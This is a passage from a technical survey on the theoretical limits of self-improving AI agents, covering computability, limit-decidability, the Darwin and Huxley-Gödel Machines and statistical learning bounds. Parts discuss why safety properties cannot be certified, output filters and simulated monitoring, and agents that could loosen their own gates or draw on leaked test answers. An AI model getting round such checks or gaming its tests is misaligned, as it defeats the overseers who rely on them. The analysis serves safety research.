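In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Bill Hibbard recounts a related debate between Legg and Yudkowsky on Legg's blog in 2006. Legg offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he only wanted to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed. Hibbard objects that intentions must be implemented in physical hardware, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. He is right that such a proof needs physical assumptions, but assuming that a chip carries out its instructions is a much smaller step than predicting what an AI will accomplish.

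### A universal predictor for a finite universe

Hibbard also argues that an elegant universal predictor does exist if we consider only sequences that our universe could generate. He relies on a result in Legg's own paper. If some program prints the first *n* bits of a sequence in fewer than 2^*n* steps, for all large enough *n*, then one short predictor learns the sequence:

```
predict(the n bits so far):
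    run every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps
    keep those that print the n bits so far and at least one more
    return the next bit of the first one kept, or 1 if there are none
```

The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history. Since 2^400 is larger than that, Hibbard concludes that the predictor can learn any sequence that our universe can generate.

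Hibbard says the predictor is too slow to run in the universe it is meant to predict. After 200 bits, it has to run about 2^201 programs for 2^201 steps each, or roughly 10^121 steps for a single prediction. That is ten times Lloyd's estimate of the number of steps the universe has performed in its entire history. The guarantee that the predictor's errors eventually stop is also weak in a finite universe, because they might stop only after the last bit the universe has time to produce. Legg regarded the restricted problem as trivial when the predictor has unlimited resources. Hibbard leaves open whether any predictor efficient enough to run could learn everything the universe can generate.

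How well a predictor performs may depend on the other agents in its environment. Hibbard describes a game in which a predictor tries to guess the next move of an *evader*, which sees the guesses and tries to avoid matching them. He proves that whichever side has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents eventually wins every round. In his experiments with simple learning programs, the winner of each round gained memory and the loser lost some. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually gained all the memory and kept it. Making more moves random stabilised the game, since nobody can predict a truly random move more than half the time.

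### Where a self-modifying agent can get new bits

If a strong predictor has to be complex, a simple agent can become one only by gaining complexity. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents improve without outside information about how to do it. Yampolskiy summarises Mahoney's own 2010 analysis of a program that writes an improved version of itself, which writes a further improvement, and so on. Mahoney proves that the complexity of the *n*th version grows at most logarithmically with *n*.

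Because nothing enters the system from outside, anyone who has the first version and the number *n* can reproduce the *n*th version by running the process. A full description of the *n*th version therefore needs only those two things. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so a billion rewrites can add about 30 bits to the description, plus a small overhead.

The same reasoning applies to single steps. For a deterministic program that receives no input:

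```
K(state after t steps) ≤ K(starting state) + log₂ t + a small overhead
```

For *t* = 10³⁰, the logarithm is just under 100. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second would need 32 million years to gain those 100 bits. The overhead is about 13 bits to mark where *t* ends, plus a fixed instruction to run the program for *t* steps.

Yampolskiy also reports a stricter claim, that a machine can't output another machine more complex than itself. This is slightly too strong. A short program that counts upwards forever will eventually reach numbers a million bits long, and most of those are far more complex than the program. But it takes about 2^1,000,000 steps to get there, because the complexity a program can add grows at most with the logarithm of its running time.

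Any further bits must come from data or randomness. A one-gigabyte download can add as many as eight billion bits, and each coin flip can add one. Most real agents receive plenty of both, so the bound hardly restricts them.

More bits don't necessarily make an agent more capable. Yudkowsky makes this point in the essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, noting that random bits also raise an agent's complexity. Legg's predictor, for example, needs the particular bits that spell out *h* to learn every sequence up to complexity *n*. Coin flips have about one chance in 2^(*n*+1) of producing those bits, and for large *n* an agent that got them by luck couldn't prove that it had them.

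An agent can learn from data which of many possible worlds it lives in, but it can't work this out by thinking alone. Such information can be lost permanently. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) discusses *model collapse*, in which successive language models learn from the outputs of earlier ones and become less varied. The paper interprets this as a fall in the entropy or Kolmogorov complexity of the training data.

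Suppose 1% of a model's texts mention a rare fact, and its successor learns only from 100 of the model's texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it from them. Mahoney's bound only limits how much complexity a closed system can gain, so it doesn't explain this loss. It also doesn't explain why language models that revise their own answers without outside feedback often stop improving after a few rounds, as Zhang and colleagues report.

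### Becoming better without new bits

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long a program runs, but speed matters a great deal in practice. Suppose a program computes all the prime numbers up to a trillion and stores them in a table. The table fills many gigabytes but adds almost nothing to the program's complexity, because a short program can produce it. The program can then answer questions about these primes far faster by looking them up.

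Skill can also grow with little added complexity. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. A program that learns by playing against itself, using a fixed procedure instead of random choices, can go from a beginner's strength to a master's while its complexity grows by only the few dozen bits needed to record how long it has practised. Some improvements reduce complexity. If a program predicts how far a ball will fall by consulting a thousand stored measurements, replacing them with the formula makes the program shorter and more accurate.

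In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program of about 400 bits that simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves and builds a civilisation spanning many galaxies. By definition, everything that happens there, taken as a whole, has a complexity of about 400 bits. He accepts that a self-improving mind with no input has limits, and thinks it could never work out how many symbols a 100-state busy beaver writes. But the simulated civilisation couldn't either, so this limit leaves such a mind room to become far more capable than any person.

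## What trial and error can settle in the limit

No single algorithm can compute, for every number of states, how many symbols the busy beaver writes. Yet a simple program can arrive at the right number for 100 states. It runs all the 100-state machines side by side and displays the largest number of symbols that any halted machine has written so far. There are finitely many such machines, so eventually all those that will ever halt have halted. From then on the display is correct and never changes. But nobody watching can tell when this has happened, because a machine that is still running might yet halt with more symbols.

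Hilary Putnam, in 1965, and E. Mark Gold, in 1967, formalized this kind of trial and error. A question is *limit-decidable* if some algorithm outputs a guess *g*(*x*, *t*) for each instance *x* at each stage *t* = 1, 2, 3, …, and its guesses for each instance eventually settle on the right answer. The algorithm must halt with a guess at every stage, but it need not indicate when its guesses have settled. Legg's predictors learn a sequence in the same sense.

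The halting problem is limit-decidable. To guess whether program *p* halts on input *x*, use this:

```
g(p, x, t):
    run p on x for t steps
    if p has stopped: return "yes"; else: return "no"
```

If a program *p* halts at step 5,000, the guesses about whether it halts are "no" for the first 4,999 stages and "yes" from then on. If *p* never halts, the guess is always "no", which is correct.

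### The limit lemma

In 1959, Joseph Shoenfield published the *limit lemma*, which identifies exactly which questions trial and error can settle in the limit. A question is limit-decidable if and only if an algorithm could decide it with a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question about whether a program halts.

A halting oracle can replace trial and error when the guesses eventually settle. At each stage, we use the oracle to check whether a search for a later, different guess would ever halt. If it would not, the current guess is final.

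Conversely, suppose an algorithm decides the question with a halting oracle. At stage *t*, we run the algorithm for *t* steps. Whenever it queries the oracle about a program, we run that program for *t* steps and answer "yes" if it has stopped and "no" otherwise. Our guess is the algorithm's output, or "no" if it hasn't finished. With a real oracle, the algorithm would finish after finitely many steps and queries, so once *t* is large enough, all our answers are correct, and so is our guess.

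Lu (2026) points out in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* that if an algorithm could always find a stage at which the trial-and-error guess is right, we could output that guess and stop, so the question would be decidable. The halting problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can do this for it, even though the guess about each program changes at most once. A rule such as "stop after 1,000 unchanged guesses" gives the wrong answer for a program that halts at step 1,001.

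### Sorting questions about agents

Suppose that we can read an agent's code and run it for as long as we like. What we can find out depends on the question:

| Question | Can an algorithm confirm every "yes"? | Can an algorithm confirm every "no"? | Limit-decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent ever solve this task? | yes | no | yes |
| Does it never take a forbidden action? | no | yes | yes |
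| Does it publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds? | no | no | no |
| Does it eventually answer every request? | no | no | no |

The last three rows come from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), which also proves a general test for properties that depend only on a program's observable behaviour. An algorithm can confirm such a property if and only if an algorithm can list finite records of behaviour such that a program has the property exactly when it matches one of them. A finite record can show that the agent has solved the task, and nothing the agent does later undoes it. No finite record can show that the agent never takes a forbidden action, because the next action may be forbidden.

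Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 up and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, but there are no exceptions below 4 × 10¹⁸. So far, the trial-and-error guess has always been "never opens the safe". If the conjecture is true, this guess is correct and will never change, but running the program for longer will never establish that.

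If the two reports have different words in the same place, that proves the secret has leaked. But if one report is shorter than the other so far, the agent may have stopped writing it or may still be writing it slowly.

Whether an agent answers every request is beyond trial and error too. Suppose that guesses *g*(*p*, *t*) settled this for every program *p*. We could then write:

```
r(n):
    me = the text of this program
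    t = n
    while g(me, t) = "yes": t = t + 1
    return 0
```

If the guesses about `r` settle on "yes", the loop never ends for large enough *n*, so `r` leaves some requests unanswered. If they settle on "no", the loop ends for every *n*, so `r` answers every request. The final guess is wrong in both cases. Putnam's argument against a universal computable predictor, as Sterkenburg presents it, uses the same trick.

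A deadline makes the question easier. Whether the agent answers every request within a minute is limit-decidable, because a single late answer shows that it doesn't.

Trial and error can also settle some comparisons that a gate with one final verdict can't. Under the one-task score of Moser and colleagues, an agent can guess that *q* improves on *p* whenever *q* has output 1 and *p* hasn't yet. This guess changes at most twice and ends up right. The agent could install *q* provisionally, keep running *p* in the background, and switch back if *p* also outputs 1. But if the score is 1 for answering every request and 0 otherwise, even provisional verdicts may never settle.

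### When the only evidence is the harm

Whether an agent ever solves a given task and whether it ever takes a forbidden action are both limit-decidable, but a wrong guess about the second can be much more serious. Until the agent solves the task, we guess that it never will, and if we are wrong, we have only had to wait. We likewise guess that an agent is safe until it takes a forbidden action, so anyone who runs a dangerous agent for as long as the guess is "safe" will run it until it does harm.

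A skilled attacker can look for the harm in advance. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a program that proposes exploits, meaning inputs that make another program do what it must never do. A checker tests each proposal and reports "unsafe" at the first success. If none succeeds within a number of tries set in advance by an algorithm, the checker reports "no exploit". They prove that "unsafe" is always correct. Better proposals find more exploits within the limit, but however good they are, "no exploit" is wrong for infinitely many programs. If it were wrong for only finitely many, a programmer could add those exceptions to the code and get an algorithm that decides safety, but no such algorithm exists.

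Running a copy of the agent in a simulation can reveal a forbidden action without causing the harm. If the copy stays an hour ahead of the real agent and receives the same inputs, a forbidden action by the copy gives an hour's warning. However, the copy needs the next hour's inputs in advance, and those may depend on people who haven't yet decided what to type. The simulator could try every possible input, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the input's length. An output filter doesn't need a forecast, because it blocks a forbidden output when the agent produces it.

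### Rewriting does not extend the reach

Lu shows that an agent's resources limit which questions it can become able to decide by rewriting itself. Let *A* stand for these resources, which include every database, teacher or other source of answers that the agent can consult. Let *C*(*A*) be the class of yes-or-no questions that some program with access to *A* can decide, with no limit on time or memory. If the whole process of rewriting and answering always ends with the right answer, the question was in *C*(*A*) from the beginning, even if the agent's first version couldn't decide it.

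The proof is that a single fixed program with access to *A* can simulate every version in turn. The agent may replace its solver, its tests, its method of improvement and even the interpreter that runs its code, but each replacement is a computation the fixed program can carry out. This holds for any number of rewrites, provided that each run ends. So an agent with only ordinary computers never becomes able to decide the halting problem.

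Storing a finite number of a teacher's answers doesn't enlarge the class either, since a programmer could have included them in the first version. Access to a new source of answers may enlarge it, even if the agent's code stays the same. Access to a language model that runs under a computable step limit doesn't, because a program can simulate the model.

The theorem does not limit self-improvement in practice. *C*(*A*) contains every question that any computer program can decide, and an agent can become faster and more accurate indefinitely without going beyond *C*(*A*). Lu's example is an agent that stores more and more answers in a table, so the range of questions it can answer quickly never stops growing.

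The theorem does require the process to finish. If the process may revise its answer forever, the limit lemma applies, and trial and error settles the halting problem. A limit of limits settles still more, such as whether an agent answers every request. For each number *N*, trial and error can settle whether the agent answers its first *N* requests. If the agent leaves some request unanswered, the answers are "no" from some *N* onwards; otherwise they are all "yes". But an observer would have to complete an infinite process for each *N* before moving on to the next. A thousand layers of programs that improve one another don't compute a limit of limits, because each layer does only a finite computation.

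### Learning a rule and knowing that one has finished

An agent may learn a correct rule and still be unable to tell that it has. Suppose a teacher knows a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every whole number. The agent knows that the rule depends on at most the last three binary digits, and that the answer is 1 if an odd number of the digits used are 1s. The agent doesn't know which of the three digits, if any, the rule uses, so there are eight possible rules.

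In this example from Lu, the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, and the teacher replies 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these replies:

| Digits that count | 3 (011) | 5 (101) | 6 (110) | 1 (001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones and twos | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fours only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The question about 6 added no information. Adding the binary digits of 3 and 5 without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0, gives the digits of 6. Under all eight rules, the answer for 6 is the sum of the answers for 3 and 5, also without carrying. If the agent asks about 1 instead, only one rule fits the replies, and the agent can apply it to every number without the teacher. An agent that guessed the right rule after two questions would also be right about every number, but the replies wouldn't prove that its rule was right.

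In general, the replies determine the answer for a number exactly when its digits can be obtained by adding the digits of some of the earlier questions in this way. With *r* digits, *r* well-chosen questions are therefore enough. There are 2^*r* possible rules, and fewer than *r* yes-or-no replies cannot distinguish them all, so no deterministic method can guarantee success with fewer than *r* questions, however it rewrites itself between questions.

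The agent may freely rewrite the program that chooses its questions if a protected guard checks each question. The guard rejects any question whose answer the agent could already work out and substitutes one from a supplied list, here 1, 2 and 4. Every reply then halves the number of possible rules, so the agent finishes after three replies. The guard's guarantee, like the output filter's, doesn't depend on the part of the agent that changes.

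### Nobody can always extract the specification from code

The agent knew when to stop because it knew that only three digits matter. More generally, suppose it has a list of *N* candidate programs, each of which returns 0 or 1 on every input, and the teacher's rule is one of them. To know when to stop, it needs a finite set of test inputs such that any two candidates that agree on all the tests agree on every input. With such a set, it can finish after at most *N* − 1 questions.

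Lu proves that no algorithm can produce such a set for every list, even if the list contains only two programs. Suppose one candidate always returns 0, and the other runs a machine *T* on an input *I* for *n* steps, then returns 1 if *T* has stopped and 0 otherwise. If *T* halts on *I*, the candidates differ, so the test set must contain an *n* for which the second candidate returns 1. If *T* never halts, no such *n* exists. Running the second candidate on the tests would therefore decide the halting problem.

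Two candidates may have different code but behave identically, so a search for an input on which they disagree may never end. If the agent knows that all its candidates behave differently, it can run this search for each pair, and every search will end. Without that knowledge, the agent can still arrive at a correct set of tests by trial and error. It runs the candidates on more and more inputs and adds a test whenever it finds a disagreement that its tests had missed. The set eventually stops growing, but the agent gets no signal that it has.

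A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a family of rules with an easy proof, such as those that depend on three digits.

### Deciding when to stop without a guarantee

In practice, developers often stop training when the results stop changing. Lu compared this with other stopping rules in computer experiments on hidden rules of the same kind, with 200 tasks each for 8, 12 and 16 digits. The teacher never made a mistake. In one condition, nine inputs in ten came from a fixed quarter of the possible inputs, and the rest came from the full set. Dismissing the teacher counted as a failure if the agent's rule would be wrong on more than 2% of inputs.

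| When the agent dismissed the teacher | Dismissed | Dismissed with over 2% error | Average number of answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| After as many answers as digits | 100% | 65.3% | 12 |
| After twice as many | 100% | 33.8% | 24 |
| When its predictions were stable | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 |
| After passing a statistical test | 88.0% | 0% | 1,033 |
| When random examples had determined the rule | 76.0% | 0% | 29 |
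| After asking the questions on a supplied list | 100% | 0% | 12 |

Predictions counted as "stable" when those for 128 other inputs had stayed the same at two successive checks. Stopping at that point failed in 193 of 600 trials, only slightly fewer than stopping after twice as many answers as digits. Predictions can stay the same because no rare example has arrived to change them. An agent can then be right about the whole frequent quarter but wrong about half of all possible inputs, which gives it an error rate of 5%.

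The statistical test required 252 correct predictions in a row on fresh examples. An agent with an error rate above 2% has at most about a 0.6% chance of passing on one attempt, and it got at most eight attempts, so its chance of passing at least once was at most 5%. This test required far more answers than the supplied list, but it didn't require knowing which digits could matter.

When only one input in a hundred came from the full set, an agent could be wrong about half of all possible inputs and still have an error rate of 0.5%. The statistical test let the agent dismiss the teacher in 90.7% of trials, and its error rate never exceeded 2%. In only 4.8% of trials did random examples determine the whole rule before the agent reached its limit of four answers per digit. The decision to stop therefore depends on whether even one rare mistake would be unacceptable.

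Another experiment tested whether an agent benefits from revising its list of questions. In each of 40 repetitions with 12 digits, the agent learned six rules, and the set of frequent inputs changed after the third rule. For each rule, the revising agent tried 64 small edits to its list and kept those that scored better on a sample of inputs. The score was the share of inputs whose answers the replies would already determine, averaged over the stages before the agent finished.

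After the change, the true average was 50% for the revising agent and 9% for one that kept its original list. A simple fixed method, which always asked the question that would settle the most inputs in the current sample, reached 53% in about a ninth of the revising agent's computing time. All three needed exactly 12 answers to finish. The tasks were artificial and involved no language model. The procedure for making edits never changed, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can improve its own method of improvement. Before the change, the revising agent also accepted edits that raised its score on the sample, although its true average was already as high as possible.

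## Agents that rewrite themselves by experiment

Coding agents can rewrite more of themselves than the revising agent in Lu's experiment could. They are language models with tools for reading, writing and running programs, and their tools and instructions are ordinary code. Improving that code is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at improving itself.

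Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that tests new versions of itself on a set of programming problems. The original Gödel machine would instead require a proof that a rewrite is useful.

### The loop

```
archive = the first agent and its score
repeat 80 times:
    parent = an agent drawn at random from the archive,
             favouring high scores and few children
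    child = the parent's rewrite of its own code
    score = the share of test problems that child solves
    if child can still edit code: add child and score to the archive
```

The first agent is deliberately simple. Its language model has one tool for running commands and another for viewing or replacing whole files.

The chance of choosing a given parent is proportional to this weight, where *a* is the share of problems it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code:

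```
weight = 1 / (1 + e^(-10(a - 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)
```

An agent that solves 50% of the problems and has four such children has a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none has a weight of 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to continue from the weaker agent. Every agent has some chance of selection unless its score is perfect.

A separate language model reads the record of a problem that the parent failed to solve. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on its own code, which produces the child.

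The child first attempts 10 problems, which test whether it can still edit code, and then another 50. On SWE-bench, the harder of the two sets of problems, an agent attempts 140 more if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive.

Unusually, the archive accepts any child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Scores only affect which agents are likely to have children. Accepting a bad change does little harm because the parent stays in the archive and can produce other children.

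An agent can rewrite its tools, instructions and workflow, but not the weights of its language model, the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive, or the test problems. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining the model and rewriting the search process to future work. The agents run in an isolated environment with time limits, and people monitor the agents' changes.

### What 80 rewrites achieved

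SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects and uses hidden tests to check proposed fixes. Polyglot contains smaller exercises in several programming languages. In results from 2025, the best agent's score after 80 rounds had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified problems and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. A leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same 200 problems.

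The successful changes resemble ordinary software engineering. One let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another made the agent start again if its proposed fix changed nothing besides test files, up to a limit of three attempts. Later versions produced several solutions and had a language model choose among them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents.

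Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three variants:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always rewrites the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the rewrites | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row tests whether the agents get better at rewriting. When the first agent made every rewrite, progress soon slowed, and only 32.5% of the new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The last row shows the system without the archive. One poor rewrite then makes all the later ones harder, and the score on Polyglot didn't rise.

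The comparison holds the number of rounds constant, but not the cost. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, while a run of either variant in the last two rows cost about $10,000. Some of the full system's advantage may therefore come from using more computation. Zhang and colleagues argue that a variant whose progress has stalled might never catch up, but they didn't test this by running the variants on the full system's budget.

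The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. On SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best one 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the agents had evolved with o3-mini, the first agent and the best one scored almost the same after a switch to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.0% and 33.3%).

### SWE-bench since then

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability, as the news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch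 AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

These faults make the absolute scores hard to interpret, but they don't explain away the rise from 20% to 50%. The first and last agents used the same frozen model and were scored on the same tests, so anything the model had memorized in training was available from the start. A rewrite could still have helped the model recall a known fix or guess what a faulty test required.

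The proposals for improvement could also have leaked test answers to the agents, because the model that wrote them could read the hidden tests for the failed problem. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and rewrites by hand and found no sign that agents had stored answers to particular tests. Better evidence is that the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, although the search that produced it had used no Polyglot problems. The best agent from the Polyglot run showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20.0%.

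### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors parents with high scores, on the assumption that agents that are good at programming are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption on finished family trees of agents by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's trees, the correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction.

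One reason is that a score based on a few dozen problems depends partly on luck. Another is that the benchmark rewards fixing bugs in other people's code, whereas a good ancestor needs code that its descendants can build on. For example, a long list of special instructions might gain an agent a few points but make every later change harder.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, a biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants. It adds up the problems that members of the clade have solved and divides by the number they have attempted. Suppose that two agents and their children have each attempted 10 problems:

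| | Agent's own score | Children's scores | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 3, 2 and 3 of 10 | 14/40 = 35% |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 | 5, 6 and 7 of 10 | 22/40 = 55% |

Agent A has the better score, but B is the better choice of parent.

The machine draws a random number for each agent from a range around its clade's estimate and picks the agent with the highest number, so it doesn't always choose the clade with the highest estimate. The range is wide for clades with few results, so they can be picked even if their estimates are lower, and the range narrows as the budget runs out.

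The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from rewriting. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a fixed batch of problems and finishes the batch even if the agent keeps failing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine runs one test at a time, mostly on agents that have done well. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, with an average of fewer than 15 tests each.

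Wang, Piękos and colleagues started each method with the same agent and gave it 800 tests. One of the methods they compared against was SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that builds on the best version so far.

| Method | SWE-bench (60 problems) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
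| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The new machine cuts computing time by a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. Some of this reduction comes from better scheduling, since the machine starts another job whenever a processor becomes free. Its lead in accuracy, 56.7% to 53.3%, is less certain because it amounts to two problems out of 60.

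The clade estimate predicted the best descendant much better than the agents' own scores did, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. To keep the test fair, Wang, Piękos and colleagues left the branch containing the best descendant out of each estimate. These correlations give more weight to agents with more tests. When every agent on SWE-bench counts equally, the advantage is smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 for the clade estimate and 0.41 for the agents' own scores.

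In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 problems from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the first agent. The relative gain was about 15% in both cases, which suggests that the improvement was not only specific to the test problems. A leading human-designed agent using the same language model solved one fewer of the unseen problems, scoring 39.6%.

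### In what sense it approximates the Gödel machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues call the expected score of the best agent that a clade will eventually produce its *clade-metaproductivity*. They prove that anyone who knew this value exactly for every agent could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters. Nothing that happens earlier earns or costs any reward.
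- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a problem doesn't depend on when it attempts the problem or on what has happened before.
- Searching for proofs uses up none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses up exactly one unit of the budget.

Under these assumptions, a Gödel machine has to prove that continuing from the child will lead to a better final agent than continuing from the parent. A machine that can look up the value of each option doesn't need the proof, so the theorem is less surprising than it sounds. The assumptions also remove most of what made the original problem hard. Schmidhuber's machine has a single lifetime, earns rewards throughout it, and uses up some of it searching for proofs.

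The Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't have the exact values either, so it estimates them with an average over the agents that already exist. Clade-metaproductivity, however, concerns the best agent still to come. If three equally tested agents in a clade score 10%, 10% and 70%, their average is 30%, so the clade ranks below one with three agents at 40%, even though it contains the strongest agent. Testing the stronger agents more often reduces this error, because they then count for more in the average. But the theorem doesn't limit how far decisions based on the estimate can differ from those of a Gödel machine.

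### How much an agent can change and still learn

Both machines rely on the assumption that an agent that does well on the test problems will also do well on new ones. Statistical learning theory studies when this is justified. In the simplest case, a learner sees examples labelled 0 or 1 and picks a rule from some family to label new examples.

The *capacity* of a family, also called its VC dimension, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "1 if *x* is at least *k*, otherwise 0" have capacity 1, because they can give a single point either label, but none of them gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For rules that label *x* by the sign of a polynomial of degree up to *d*, the capacity is *d* + 1.

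A good fit to the training examples is weaker evidence of accuracy on new ones when a model has high capacity. Suppose an agent raises the degree of its polynomials whenever this improves the fit to its 1,000 examples, so each change looks like an improvement when the agent makes it. By degree 999 it can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, and the fit is no longer evidence of how well it will predict new examples.

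Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a version of this for self-modifying agents. The family of all rules that an agent could ever reach by rewriting itself is learnable if and only if the family has finite capacity. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever their source.

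The condition applies to all the reachable rules together. Suppose each version of an agent contains one fixed table of answers. Each version alone has a capacity of 0, because a single rule can't give a point both labels. But if the agent can rewrite itself to contain any table, the combined family can label any set of points in every way, so its capacity is infinite.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that the mathematics is classical learning theory and that the new part is the family they apply it to. It is less clear how much the theorem restricts real agents. A computer with *n* bits of memory can hold at most 2ⁿ different rules, so its capacity is at most *n*. The condition therefore holds for every agent with a fixed amount of memory. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the limit is over 100 billion, which is finite but far too large to give a useful guarantee.

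The guarantee is also demanding, since the same number of examples must be enough for every possible source of data. Learning theory has weaker guarantees that let this number depend on how complicated the right rule is, and polynomials of unlimited degree satisfy one of them. Large neural networks often do well on new data, although worst-case theory does not guarantee it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept this, but reply that a self-modifying agent can keep adding capacity until no such guarantee remains.

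Finite capacity doesn't guarantee that an agent can still learn after a rewrite reduces its memory. Rules of the form "output 1 if *x* is at least *k*" have a capacity of only 1, but an agent that has cut itself down to 100 memory states can't represent more than 100 values of *k*. Wang, Dorchen and Jin show that such a change can make a learnable problem unlearnable.

### Two gates and a sample size

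To keep a self-modifying agent within the theorem's limit, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose the *Two-Gate rule*. The designers set aside some examples for validation and, before looking at them, fix a family of rules with a capacity of at most *K*. The agent may then make a change only if it passes two checks:

1. The error on the validation examples falls by at least 2ε + τ.
2. Every rule that the changed agent could choose belongs to the fixed family.

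Here ε is a margin for sampling error and τ is the smallest real improvement that the designers want. With high probability, the measured error of every rule in the family is within ε of its true error. In the worst case, the old rule's measured error is ε too high and the new rule's is ε too low, which accounts for 2ε of the measured improvement. The rest, which is at least τ, is real.

The same validation examples can serve for any number of changes, because the margin covers the whole family at once. But the improvements must eventually stop. If the first rule is wrong 30% of the time, the best rule in the family is wrong 10% of the time and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

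The margin depends on the number of validation examples *n* and on δ, the probability that the guarantee fails:

```
ε = c × √( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n )
```

Wang, Dorchen and Jin don't specify the constant *c*, so we assume it is 1. For polynomials of degree up to 99, *K* is 100. With δ = 5%, the logarithm is about 3. A margin of two percentage points then requires 103/0.02², or about 257,500 examples. Even then, a change has to reduce the measured error by five points to guarantee a real reduction of one. Halving the margin would take over a million examples, and so would keeping the original margin if *c* were 2.

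Typical benchmarks are much too small for this check. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the margin is about nine points even with a capacity of only 1, so a single change would have to raise the score by at least 18 points. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's entire gain of 8.2 points on that benchmark would fail. The gain could still be real, because the check protects against the worst case and rejects many real improvements.

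It isn't clear how to apply the second check to a coding agent, which can write any program. Wang, Dorchen and Jin say a key open problem is to find a computable limit on capacity that still holds when several parts change at once. Their guarantee also fails if the agent can loosen its own gates. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't change how the system chooses parents or admits children, but nothing limits the capacity of the programs they write.

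### What more computation buys

A developer with more computing power can generate more candidates and test each one for longer. Generating more candidates raises the chance that one of them is good, but also the chance that one gets a high score by luck.

Suppose 100 agents all have a true success rate of 40%, and each attempts 50 problems. The best of them will solve about 58% on average, so a developer who picks the winner will see an 18-point improvement that doesn't exist. With 10,000 equally good agents, the best score rises to about 67%. Giving each of the original 100 agents 500 problems instead lowers the best score to about 45.5%.

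The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot fit this pattern. The first agent scored 14.0% on the 50 problems that guided the search and 14.2% on the full benchmark, so the sample was about as hard as the rest. The best agent scored 38.0% on the sample but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but a developer who looked only at the sample would have overestimated it.

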